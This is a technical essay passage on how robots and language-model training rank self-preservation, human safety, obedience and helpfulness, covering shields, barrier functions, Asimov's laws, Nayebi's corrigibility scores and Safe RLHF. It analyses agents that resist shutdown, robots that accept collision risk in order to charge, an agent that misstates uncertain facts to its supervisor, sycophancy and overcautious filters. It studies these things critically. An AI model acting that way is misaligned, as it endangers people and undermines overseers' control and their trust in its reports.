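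A strict shield on the delivery robot would block both routes, because each can end in a collision, and leave only Stop. A looser, probabilistic shield blocks an action if its chance of leading to a collision is above a threshold, even if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. With a threshold of 0.5% per decision, the robot takes the detour on every run. It charges 80% of the time instead of the 84% that the average limit allows, but nobody faces the corridor's 2% risk. The permitted risks still add up, and a robot that takes the detour daily has a 31% chance of a collision within a year.

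The agent may come to depend on the filter. If the filter blocks a dangerous action and the agent receives no penalty for proposing it, training does not discourage such proposals. If someone later removes the filter to save computing time, the agent will not have learned to avoid dangerous actions.

### Control barrier functions

A robot with continuous speeds and positions has too many states to list. A *control barrier function* describes the safe region by a smooth function $h(x)$ that is zero or more inside it and negative outside. The filter permits an action only if it keeps $h$ from falling too quickly:

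$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If the condition always holds, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts in the safe region never leaves it. When the agent proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the condition.

Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from a person who is standing still. With $x$ as the distance in metres, $h = x - 0.5$. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot{h} = -v$, and with $\alpha = 1$ per second the condition becomes $v \le x - 0.5$. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, and it must stop at half a metre.

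This example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real robot needs room to brake, so $h$ must also subtract the braking distance, $v^2/(2b)$ for a maximum deceleration $b$. At 1 metre per second with $b = 0.5$ metres per second squared, the braking distance is 1 metre. The proof also assumes accurate positions and continuous checking, so the designer has to add a margin for measurement errors and for movement between the computer's checks. The main difficulty is finding a function $h$ for which the robot's motors can always satisfy the condition.

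### When no permitted action remains

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second, the condition becomes $v \le x - 0.5 - 1.2$, so at a distance of 1 metre the robot has to back away at 0.7 metres per second. If it can reverse at only 0.3 metres per second, or has a wall behind it, no action satisfies the condition.

A correctly built strict shield cannot run out of actions inside its set, because the set excludes every state where that could happen. It can run out if the model is wrong or the robot starts outside the set. A probabilistic shield with a fixed threshold can also run out in normal use, for example if the robot is blocking a fire exit and the only way to clear it carries a 1% risk, which exceeds the threshold.

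The designer has to supply a fallback for these cases. Taking the action with the lowest estimated risk is generally better than stopping, which is the obvious choice for a slow robot. A stopped robot can block an exit, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Choosing the lowest-risk action amounts to a strict ranking for that one decision. The program should also record each use of the fallback, since frequent use means the model or the threshold is wrong.

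A filter can also fail by being too cautious. In a crowd, every movement may break the condition, and the robot then waits until its battery runs out. Its need to charge can't override the filter, as the designer intended. If a robot with a dead battery is a hazard in a crowd, the model has to include that hazard.

### Avoiding fatal states without a reward

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes a simulated agent that preserves itself without any reward. Its internal needs, such as energy, are states with their own dynamics, and some of these states are fatal, meaning the agent can't leave them once it enters. The agent chooses goals by how much they increase its *empowerment*, a measure of how many different outcomes it can reliably bring about. In a world without chance, a robot that can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. With an empty battery it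 can reach only its current position, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, so it has a reason to charge before the battery runs out.

Treating needs as states also prevents some kinds of endless accumulation. In a passage quoted in the Alignment Forum post *Reward is not necessary*, Ringstrom gives the example of a video game that caps a player's money at 999. A standard reward for money keeps growing past the cap, but a state that records the money stops at 999.

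Empowerment protects the agent's own options. Hitting a pedestrian leaves the robot able to reach the same eight rooms, so the measure gives it no reason to avoid the collision. The designer has to add people's safety as a separate constraint. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, provide for this with an agent that maximises the probability $\kappa$ of reaching a goal without violating a constraint:

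$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \left[ f_g f_c + (1 - f_g)\,f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\,\kappa(x') \right]$$

For each state and action, $f_g$ is the chance of reaching the goal and $f_c$ is the chance of violating no constraints. Among actions that tie on $\kappa$, the agent takes the one that reaches the goal soonest.

For the delivery robot, $\kappa$ gives the same scores as the product of needs, so the robot takes the corridor, with a score of about 0.97, and failing to charge counts as much as an injury. The equation is an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that earns 1 for reaching the goal and whose run ends if it violates a constraint. The Alignment Forum post claims that Ringstrom's earlier agent refutes the idea that maximising expected utility is the limit of agency. The 2025 equation, at least, doesn't support that claim, since maximising $\kappa$ is maximising an expected total of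 one number.

For safety, the more useful part of the 2025 design is that the agent stores the probabilities of success and of each violation separately. A designer can therefore see that the corridor's score of 0.97 includes a 2% chance of hitting someone. Using these probabilities, a filter could discard every plan with a collision risk above 0.5% before the agent compares the values of $\kappa$, and the robot would then take the detour.

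## Placing self-preservation and harm to people in the order

Rankings and filters protect whichever need the designer puts first. If the delivery robot ranks charging first, it takes the corridor, because that gives it a 99% chance of reaching the charger, compared with 80% and 0% for the other two options. It does so despite a 2% chance of hitting someone, and it would do the same if that chance were 90%. With the same algorithm and the same numbers, a robot that ranks people's safety first stops and calls for help.

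Suppose the robot also has to protect its own bodywork. Its chance of damage is 3% in the corridor, 0.5% on the detour and 1% if it stops, since a passing trolley may run into it. With bodywork ranked first, the robot takes the detour. It therefore makes a different choice for each of the three needs that could be ranked first. The lower-ranked needs never affect the choice here, because no two options tie.

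Older robots often had a fixed order of this kind. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, describes behaviour-based robots, which run several simple behaviours at once, each linking sensors to motors. Obstacle avoidance and battery charging share the top priority because the robot needs both to keep working. Such a robot avoids a person for the same reason it avoids a wall. Its designer still has to decide which of the two needs comes first when the way to the charger is full of people.

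### Asimov's laws

The most familiar ranking comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Shakerinava and colleagues cite the First Law as an example of a top objective in a lexicographic order.

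In the story, however, the two lower laws work more like weights. A robot called Speedy is sent to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury. The order was casual, so the Second Law has only a weak effect. The Third Law is stronger than usual because the robot was expensive and its makers wanted to protect it. The danger increases as Speedy approaches the pool, and it runs in circles at the distance where the two laws balance. An engineer breaks the deadlock by risking his own life, which triggers the First Law. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone to the pool whatever the danger.

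The words "through inaction" cause a different problem. Suppose there is a wet patch on the lobby floor, and someone has a 0.3% chance of slipping on it unless the robot stands beside it as a warning. Stopping where it is carries no risk if the robot counts only the harm it causes, but a 0.3% risk if it also counts the harm it could have prevented. When it counts both, the detour carries a risk of about 0.4% and standing guard carries none, so the robot stands guard until its battery runs out. Ordering it back to work makes no difference, because the First Law takes priority over the Second. Any large building contains some danger that a robot could make slightly less likely, so the lower laws would almost never affect what the robot does.

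The First Law can also conflict with itself. If a shelf is about to fall on two people and the robot can save them only by driving into a third, the rule against injuring people forbids the collision, but the rule against allowing injury requires it. A robot designed to minimize total expected injuries hits the third person, while one that ranks "do not injure" above "do not allow injury" lets the shelf fall.

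Adding up injuries can put self-preservation back at the top of the order. A robot that expects to prevent ten injuries during its working life has a reason to injure one person if that keeps it in service.

### A car that counts pedestrians as damage to itself

Schmalzried builds his design around the car's own condition. Inward-facing sensors monitor the bodywork, wheels, engine and battery, and the car tries to keep them all in good order. Every 50 milliseconds, a neural network turns data from outward-facing sensors, such as cameras and radar, into a map that scores each point in the surroundings from 1 (completely safe) to 0.01 (extremely dangerous). These sensors do not have to identify objects. The scores predict what contact would do to the car. The car learns them by crashing many times in simulation, which teaches it to ignore a plastic bag and avoid a wall.

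A car built only to maintain its own condition might never move, so Schmalzried artificially lowers its battery reading whenever someone enters a destination. If the trip will use 30% of the battery, the reading drops by 30 points, plus an extra amount to motivate the car. On arrival, the car earns credits that it can exchange for charging.

Schmalzried warns that this artificial hunger might lead a car with a very low battery to accept a collision to reach a charging station sooner. To prevent this, he ranks the outer shell and wheels highest and the motor and batteries lower, and says that the car should never put recharging ahead of protecting its bodywork.

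A strict ranking would prevent the trade, but Schmalzried also describes the importance of each component as a weight, and weights would only determine how much of one component the car would trade for another. With a weight of 20 on bodywork and 1 on the battery, the car would give up 4% of its bodywork to gain more than 80% of a full charge.

Ranking the car's bodywork first does little to protect pedestrians, because hitting one may only dent the bonnet. Schmalzried therefore has the simulator report near-total damage to the car whenever it hits a person. If the car has to hit either a pedestrian or a wall, it should then choose the wall.

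This gives hitting a pedestrian a large penalty, but the penalty is still on the same scale as damage to the car. Suppose hitting a pedestrian lowers the car's condition from 1 to 0.01, a loss of 0.99, and hitting the wall lowers it to 0.4, a loss of 0.6. A 60% chance of hitting the pedestrian then has an expected loss of 0.594, so a car that averages over outcomes would take that chance to avoid a certain crash into the wall. Ranking bodywork above battery cannot prevent this, because both losses count as damage to the bodywork.

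The scale also caps each loss at 0.99, so a crash that wrecks the car counts as much as killing a pedestrian, and killing two pedestrians counts no more than killing one. An ordinary weighted sum would at least let the designer give harm to people a larger weight.

Schmalzried expects the false damage reports to produce cars that "fear" humans. A car that has learned to see people as the greatest threat to itself will stay as far from them as it can, which makes it useless for picking up passengers. The fear could also spread, because the cars share records of unexpected damage. If vandals attack one car, others might learn from its record that all humans are dangerous, so Schmalzried wants people to check the records before other cars use them.

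His main remedy is a speed threshold below which the car no longer treats people as a special threat. Carrying passengers also earns the car credits towards energy and maintenance. But a car moving at walking pace can still run over someone's foot or knock down a child, and below the threshold its only reason to avoid this is the small dent it might suffer. A penalty that shrank gradually as the car slowed, in line with the likely injury, would reduce the fear without leaving this gap.

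When the car carries passengers, it also accounts for their expected injuries, using crash-test dummy data. Schmalzried admits that the car might then choose unpredictably between its passengers and a pedestrian. He suggests that people construct such scenarios by hand and correct the car's reactions. How the car ranks passengers and pedestrians would then depend on how well it generalises from those examples.

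The paper is a proposal with a short code sketch and no experiments. Both the fear and the remedies are therefore predictions.

### People before property in German law

German law treats the car as property and ranks it below people. In 2017, a government-appointed committee of experts in ethics, law and technology drew up guidelines for driverless cars. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the guidelines put protecting people ahead of protecting property and animals.

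Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added by the 2021 act on autonomous driving, requires autonomous cars to have an accident avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage (Library of Congress, 2021). If an accident is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. It must not weigh people's lives against each other by personal characteristics.

The priority applies only once an accident is unavoidable. This makes the rule workable, because every trip carries some risk of death, and a car that always put human life strictly first might never drive. But the designer must still decide when an accident counts as unavoidable. Suppose braking gives the car a 95% chance of stopping before it reaches a pedestrian, while swerving would certainly wreck a parked car but leave the pedestrian unharmed. Braking will probably avoid any damage, but the rule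 doesn't specify how likely a collision must be before protecting the pedestrian takes priority.

The ranking also doesn't settle cases with human lives on both sides. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* calls the act's treatment of such dilemmas "(non-)regulation" and criticizes Germany's aim of serving as an international role model.

Two other requirements in section 1e don't depend on comparing harms. If the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a state of minimal risk, as the delivery robot does when it stops and calls for help. A technical supervisor must also be able to deactivate the car at any time. This requirement is harder to meet than it looks for an agent that learns from reward, because the agent earns no reward while it is switched off.

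### Putting obedience above the task

An agent can resist shutdown even if nobody has given it a need for self-preservation. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, shows why. If shutdown is worth 0 from then on and continuing is worth more than 0, the agent gets a higher total by continuing. A *corrigible* agent, by contrast, lets people correct it or shut it down. To build one, Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

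| Score | How the agent earns or loses points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Gains 1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval; loses 1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | −1 to 1 |
| Switch access | Loses points for changing the expected chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| Truthfulness | Gains 1 if everything it says is true; otherwise loses 1 | −1 or 1 |
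| Low impact | Loses points for changing its prospects on a set of side goals | −1 to 0 |
| Task | Gains or loses points according to how useful the outcome is | $-B$ to $B$ |

The agent's survival is not scored separately. When a person shuts the agent down, this affects only the task score, while an agent that shuts itself down lowers its deference score as much as it would by acting without permission. The agent therefore has little reason to resist shutdown or to seek it.

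Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with large enough gaps between the weights:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5$$

The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ follow the order of the table and must decrease in that order. The number $c$ is the smallest nonzero penalty the low-impact score can give.

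With $B = 1$ and $c = -0.1$, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all the conditions. An agent that acts without approval loses 68 points on deference. It can gain at most 67 points on the other scores (44 on truthfulness, 21 on low impact and 2 on the task), so waiting for approval always scores higher.

Finite weights are enough here because deference depends on the agent's own action. The agent either waits or it doesn't, so the gap between the two is always 2. By contrast, collision risks and side effects can be arbitrarily small. Nayebi assumes that the low-impact score takes only finitely many values, which guarantees a smallest penalty. If that penalty were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the weight on low impact would have to exceed 20,000, and the weights above it would have to be even larger.

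A similar problem affects truthfulness. Nayebi's proof replaces each false sentence with a true one, but the agent can do this only if it knows which sentences are false. Suppose the delivery robot is 99% sure that the corridor is empty. With the weights above, the 1% chance that it is wrong takes 0.44 points off its expected score. If telling the supervisor that the corridor is empty would raise the expected task score by 0.5, the robot will say so. Under a strict ranking, it would say only what it was certain of, for example that its camera showed nobody.

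The scaling check also reveals the weights. If the designer multiplies the task reward by ten, the task gain can reach 20 points, while the penalty for the smallest side effect is only 2.1. The agent will then cause side effects that it previously avoided. The design passes the check only if the program caps the enlarged reward at the original limit $B$.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that shutdown commands have strict priority only if the agent's utilities are lexicographic. Such utilities are "non-Archimedean", meaning that no number of smaller goods adds up to the greater one. The paper is right if the priority has to hold for every possible gamble, but the single choice between waiting and acting doesn't require lexicographic utilities.

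The guarantee becomes much weaker when the agent acts over many steps, because future rewards can outweigh a violation now. Nayebi requires the margin by which each safety score wins to exceed

$$\frac{2M\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad M = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

He states that suitable weights exist if $\gamma$ is below 1/3, or lower still if side effects can be small. In fact, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.1, because the margin for low impact is at most $\alpha_4$, while the required order and gaps make $M$ more than 4.5 times $\alpha_4$. An agent with that discount factor values a reward two steps away at less than 1% of its full value.

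For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But if every step's reward lies between $-K$ and $K$, an agent can gain at most $2K$ in one step, while future rewards can differ by up to $2K\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. For any $\gamma$ of 1/2 or more, the future can still outweigh the present. The proof also allows for errors in the learned scores, but its bound on the chance of failure grows rapidly with the number of steps. At $\gamma = 0.1$, ten steps multiply the effect of those errors by more than a billion. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ might still behave well, but this proof does not guarantee it.

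None of the five scores directly measures harm to people. Nayebi proves that an agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm, using the example of an overseer who approves everything. With such a supervisor, the delivery robot would drive through the corridor every time. The proof that the agent does people more good than harm assumes an overseer who shuts the agent down whenever its plan is expected to be worse than shutdown.

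### When almost every action carries some risk

As with the Safety First axiom, a strict ranking that puts people first means that even the smallest difference in risk to them determines what the agent does. A parked robot might use the last of its charge to move ten centimetres away from a doorway because this lowers the chance of someone tripping by one in ten million.

Estimation errors make this worse. If two routes each carry a collision risk of about 0.1%, and those risks differ by one in a million, the robot would need about two billion trials of each route to reduce the random error in its comparison to the size of that difference. With fewer trials, chance largely determines which route it chooses.

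Philosophers have raised the same objection to absolute moral rules. In 2006, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith considered someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them, but he may not know about the danger. If any chance that he is innocent rules out shooting, the rule forbids it even when his guilt is 99.99% certain.

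The rule could instead permit shooting when the chance of innocence is below a threshold, such as 5%. But suppose two skiers are on different slopes, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting either one, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, so shooting both would exceed the threshold.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that theories with strict priorities risk being irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding, or paradoxical. The delivery robot can have all three faults. If people's safety counts only when a collision is certain, it never counts, since even the corridor's risk is only 2%. If it counts at any probability, the robot always stops. If it counts only above a threshold, the robot may take several actions that are acceptable separately but unacceptable together.

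How much the objection matters depends on the machine. A delivery robot that stops too often is a nuisance, and its owner may accept that. A car can't follow the same policy on a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous.

### Thresholds, slack and limits on total risk

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that strict priorities can offer satisfactory guidance in risky situations. One way to make them workable is to ignore risks below a threshold. Suppose the robot treats any collision risk under 0.15% per action as zero. It can then take the detour, which has a 0.1% risk, but not the corridor. As with slack, even a tiny gain in charging justifies a risk below the threshold.

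The threshold also depends on what counts as one action. If the robot decides separately on each of 20 equal stretches of the corridor, each stretch carries a risk of about 0.1% and passes. The robot therefore drives the whole way, and its total risk is

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 0.0198$$

This is almost exactly the 2% risk that the threshold was supposed to rule out. Looking ahead doesn't necessarily help. Some filters assume that the robot will act as safely as possible after the current step, so they can approve every stretch because the robot could still turn back. A robot that makes ten decisions a second splits the journey this way automatically, even if nobody intends it to.

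Slack has the same weakness, although it measures risk against the safest available option instead of against zero, which leaves the robot a choice when every option is dangerous. Small differences in risk can add up and make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose three routes have collision risks of 0.1%, 0.25% and 0.4% and charging chances of 70%, 80% and 90%, and the slack is 0.2 percentage points. In pairwise comparisons, the robot prefers the 80% route to the 70% route and the 90% route to the 80% route. But it prefers the 70% route to the 90% route, because their risks differ by 0.3 points. If it meets the alternatives one at a time, it can keep switching for ever.

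A limit on the total risk of a run prevents splitting within that run, because the risks of the stretches count together. The table shows the robot's choices when it treats the corridor as one action and when it decides on each of the 20 stretches:

| Rule | Corridor as one action | Corridor as 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Stop | Stop |
| Weighted sum, ratio 50 | Detour | Detour |
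| Threshold of 0.15% per action | Detour | Corridor |
| Slack of 0.15 points per action | Detour | Corridor |
| Limit of 0.15% on the whole run | Detour | Detour |

Splitting a risk into smaller ones doesn't change the weighted sum, which penalizes every bit of risk, however small. The limit on the whole run works because it keeps a running total of risk, but it still lets the robot trade safety for charging until that total reaches the limit.

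The designer also has to choose the period and the machines that the limit covers. A lifetime limit of 1% would allow ten detours but forbid the eleventh, even though it would be no more dangerous than the first. From then on, the robot would have to stop whenever its battery ran low. Several robots can also split a risk between them. If 20 robots passed a parcel along the corridor, each driving one stretch, each would pose a risk of only 0.1%, but the people there would face the full 2%. A limit that protects them therefore has to cover the whole fleet.

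### Limits on the robot's own acts

Robert Nozick proposed another way to think about absolute rules in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished the goal of minimising violations of people's rights, whoever commits them, from a *side constraint*, which limits what an agent may do itself. Under a side constraint, the robot may not drive into one person to save two others from a falling shelf. It also has no duty to guard a wet floor all day, which removes most of the trouble with the phrase "through inaction".

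Risk is still a problem for constraints on acts, because a robot that drives down the corridor is only choosing to do something that might lead to hitting someone. Nozick himself asked how small a chance of harm is enough to violate a person's rights. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends constraints against this objection. He separates several types of theory that the debate had confused, and proves possibility and impossibility results about them. The impossibility results are a reason not to assume that restating a priority as a constraint solves the problem.

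One way to avoid the difficulty is to constrain conduct that the robot can check. For example, it could be required to drive slowly enough to stop within the clear space ahead, a limit that a control barrier function can enforce. Like Nayebi's deference score, this rule does not depend on estimating the probability of a rare event. Many actions comply with it equally well, so the lower needs still affect which action the robot chooses. Dividing the corridor into 20 stretches makes no difference, because the same rule applies in each.

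The rule doesn't cover the risk that remains when the robot obeys it. Someone may still step out of a doorway too close for the robot to stop. If the corridor carries a 2% risk even at a permitted speed, and charging is the only other need, the robot will take the corridor. The designer has to include the remaining risk among the lower needs. If the designer places a weighted sum of risk and charging below the speed rule, with a ratio of 50, the robot takes the detour. It can still accept some risk in order to charge, but it can't break the speed rule.

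## Blocking trade-offs in language models, and testing for them

A chatbot is also an agent with several needs. Its developer wants it to give useful answers, tell the truth and avoid helping anyone cause harm, and these aims conflict when someone asks for something dangerous. Developers often combine the aims into a single reward, in which a very helpful answer can offset the penalty for the harm it does, much as a full battery can offset the penalty for a collision.

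### Combining helpfulness and safety in one score

The standard way to shape a language model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

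The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, describe the usual method when there are several reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The developer maximises a weighted sum of their scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

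Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this.

Suppose a user asks how to unblock a drain quickly. Answer A recommends a method that works but gives off toxic gas, and scores 9 for helpfulness and −3 for safety. Answer B recommends a slower method, and scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. With equal weights, B wins by 7 to 6. If the weight on safety falls below 0.8 of the weight on helpfulness, A wins. A also wins at equal weights if its helpfulness score rises from 9 to 11, even though its method is just as toxic.

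The KL term keeps the losing answer in use. For each prompt, the best policy chooses an answer with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model gave answer A 20% of the time and B otherwise, the trained model still gives A about 8% of the time at equal weights and $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A about once in 90,000 answers. The probability of A never reaches zero, as with robots trained to vary their choices.

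Many developers use a single reward model trained on overall preferences, so the raters' tastes set the weights implicitly. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* instead trained a separate model for each of a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and then fitted weights to human preference data. Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, meaning that people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. A single reward model would have learned this preference without anyone noticing, whereas separate scores let a developer set that weight to zero.

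*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* also compared the weighted sum with other rules, including the minimum and the geometric mean. With a small model, GPT-2-medium, the differences were indistinguishable from noise. But the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, only picked the better answer overall, so the test couldn't show whether one rule led to more harmful answers than another.

### When one score is enough

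A weighted sum isn't always a mistake. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, treat the adequacy of a single score as something to test. They require three things of it:

- **Ranking:** on ordinary use, the score orders the possible answers much as a human or institutional judge would, with an average rank correlation of at least $\rho$.
- **Constraints:** a model that always picks the highest-scoring answer breaks an active constraint with probability at most $\epsilon$.
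- **Stress:** under harder conditions, such as hostile prompts, the correlation falls by at most $\delta_r$ and the chance of a violation rises by at most $\delta_c$.

The second condition can fail even when the first is easily met. A model optimised for the highest score tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, and these may include the harmful ones. Code that must pass tests and maths problems with known answers come much closer to meeting all three conditions than medical advice does.

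Zhou and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum can fail whatever its weights if it lacks information about the context. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a medical record. A detailed summary scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for the amount of personal detail, and a brief one scores 6 and 0. The detailed summary is right if the record is the user's own, and the brief one is right if it belongs to a colleague. The scores are the same in both cases, so the weighted sum selects the same summary in both and is wrong in one of them.

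The same proof shows that a strict ranking or a minimum would also fail if it received only those four numbers. The remedy is to add the missing fact, for instance as a third score that is 1 if the summary exposes someone else's data and 0 otherwise. If helpfulness, which runs from 0 to 10, and exposure are the only scores, any weight above 10 on exposure rules out the violation, by the same finite-weight argument that worked for the robot.

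The case for a constraint is stronger when the model is unsure. Suppose the weight on exposure is 20 and the model assigns a 5% probability to the record belonging to someone else. The expected penalty is 1, but the detailed summary is 3 points more helpful, so the model reveals everything. It would do the same at any probability below 15%.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose filtering first and optimising afterwards. The system keeps only the actions that satisfy every active constraint $C_j$ in context $c$, and then picks the most useful of them:

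$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}(c) = \{a : C_j(a,c) = 1 \text{ for all active } j\}, \qquad a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}(c)} U(a,c)$$

They accept that real constraints may need probability thresholds, and a threshold brings back the robot's problem of adding up small risks. But instead of giving a risky answer, a chatbot can easily ask whose record it is, admit uncertainty, refuse, or pass the request to a person, all of which Zhou and colleagues count among its possible actions. Asking requires one more message from the user and may remove the doubt altogether.

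Constraints that are too broad make the system overcautious. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that the component deciding which constraints apply may fail on unfamiliar requests. Their paper is a proposal without experiments.

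### Training under a constraint

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the constrained approach to language models. One model scores helpfulness, $r$, and another scores harm as a cost, $c$. As Li and colleagues restate it, the language model should maximise the reward, less the KL penalty, subject to

$$c(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

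A limit of zero is useful only if zero has a meaning, and preference comparisons alone don't give it one, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. The developer also needs examples labelled as safe or unsafe, so that zero marks the boundary between them.

Training handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, the self-adjusting weight that constrained robots use. One multiplier for all answers can respond only to their average cost, so a large number of very safe answers can make up for some harmful ones. Results from Li and colleagues fit this account. They trained a model with seven billion parameters, Mistral-7B, in several ways on the same safety dataset:

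| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Safety only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

Safe RLHF more than doubled helpfulness without lowering average harmlessness, whereas training on helpfulness alone made most answers harmful. About a third of Safe RLHF's answers were still harmful, although its stated constraint allows none. If the harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed, the average answer was within the limit throughout. These figures come from researchers testing a rival method, who had more reason to tune their own method than Safe RLHF. They also describe Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF.

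Their alternative is to look for updates that improve every aim at once. It builds on an older algorithm that takes the gradient for each aim and finds the shortest vector among their weighted averages. Suppose the gradient is $(2, 0)$ for safety and $(-1, 1)$ for helpfulness. An update for helpfulness alone would reduce safety. The shortest average puts a weight of 0.4 on safety and 0.6 on helpfulness, which gives $(0.2, 0.6)$. A small step in that direction improves both aims by the same amount. Li and colleagues first rescale the gradients so that the update makes more progress on aims with more room to improve.

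To a first approximation, no such step makes the model less safe, so the model can't become more helpful by becoming more harmful. But the method doesn't give safety priority over helpfulness. It stops when no direction improves both, however many harmful answers remain, and about 31% of the starting model's answers were harmful. In practice, it also estimates the directions from only the network's last layer to save memory.

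A later method, MOPO, from Agnihotri's dissertation, is closer to Safe RLHF. The developer chooses a primary aim, and MOPO maximises it while keeping the other aims above adjustable thresholds. It works on models with several billion parameters. If the primary aim is helpfulness and the threshold is on average harmlessness, the objective doesn't reward the model for becoming any safer once it reaches the threshold.

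### Letting one failure cancel the rest

A developer can also score each answer against a rubric, a list of items to meet, and let one failed item cancel the points for all the others. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, tested a reward of this kind on mathematics problems. A wrong answer gets nothing for the quality of its reasoning or for being concise. If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $Q$ and $S$ are the scores for reasoning and conciseness, each between 0 and 1, the reward with equal weights is in effect

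$$C\,(1 + Q + S)$$

Polish can no longer make up for a wrong answer. But training averages over many attempts, so conciseness can still make up for a lower chance of being right. Suppose long solutions are correct 80% of the time, with $Q = 0.7$ and $S = 0.2$, while short ones are correct 70% of the time, with $Q = 0.7$ and $S = 0.7$. Long solutions earn $0.8 \times 1.9 = 1.52$ on average and short ones earn $0.7 \times 2.4 = 1.68$, so the model learns to write short solutions and makes more mistakes. To make long solutions earn more, the developer would have to count correctness more than 2.6 times as much.

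A safety rubric also has to score a harmful answer below a refusal. If both score 0, the model loses nothing by attempting an answer that is 90% likely to be harmful, and it gains if the answer turns out well. The developer sets the gap according to how much risk of harm they will accept, so they are again choosing an exchange rate.

A cancelling item can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails the item, they all score zero, so none is reinforced.

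In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the cancelling rule still did better than adding the scores. The starting model solved 71.1% of competition problems. With a plain sum of the three rewards at equal weights, the average solution shrank from 16,300 tokens (words or parts of words) to 6,200, and accuracy fell to 55.9%. Weighting correctness 25 times as heavily raised accuracy to 70.0%. With the cancelling rule and equal weights, the model solved about 73.4%.

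This is unusually direct evidence that a language model will trade correctness for brevity when the reward allows it. The comparison used one training run per method and no weight above 25, so it doesn't show that every weight would fail. The model also stayed wordier under the cancelling rule than under the 25-to-1 sum.

### Choosing a teacher by the first failure

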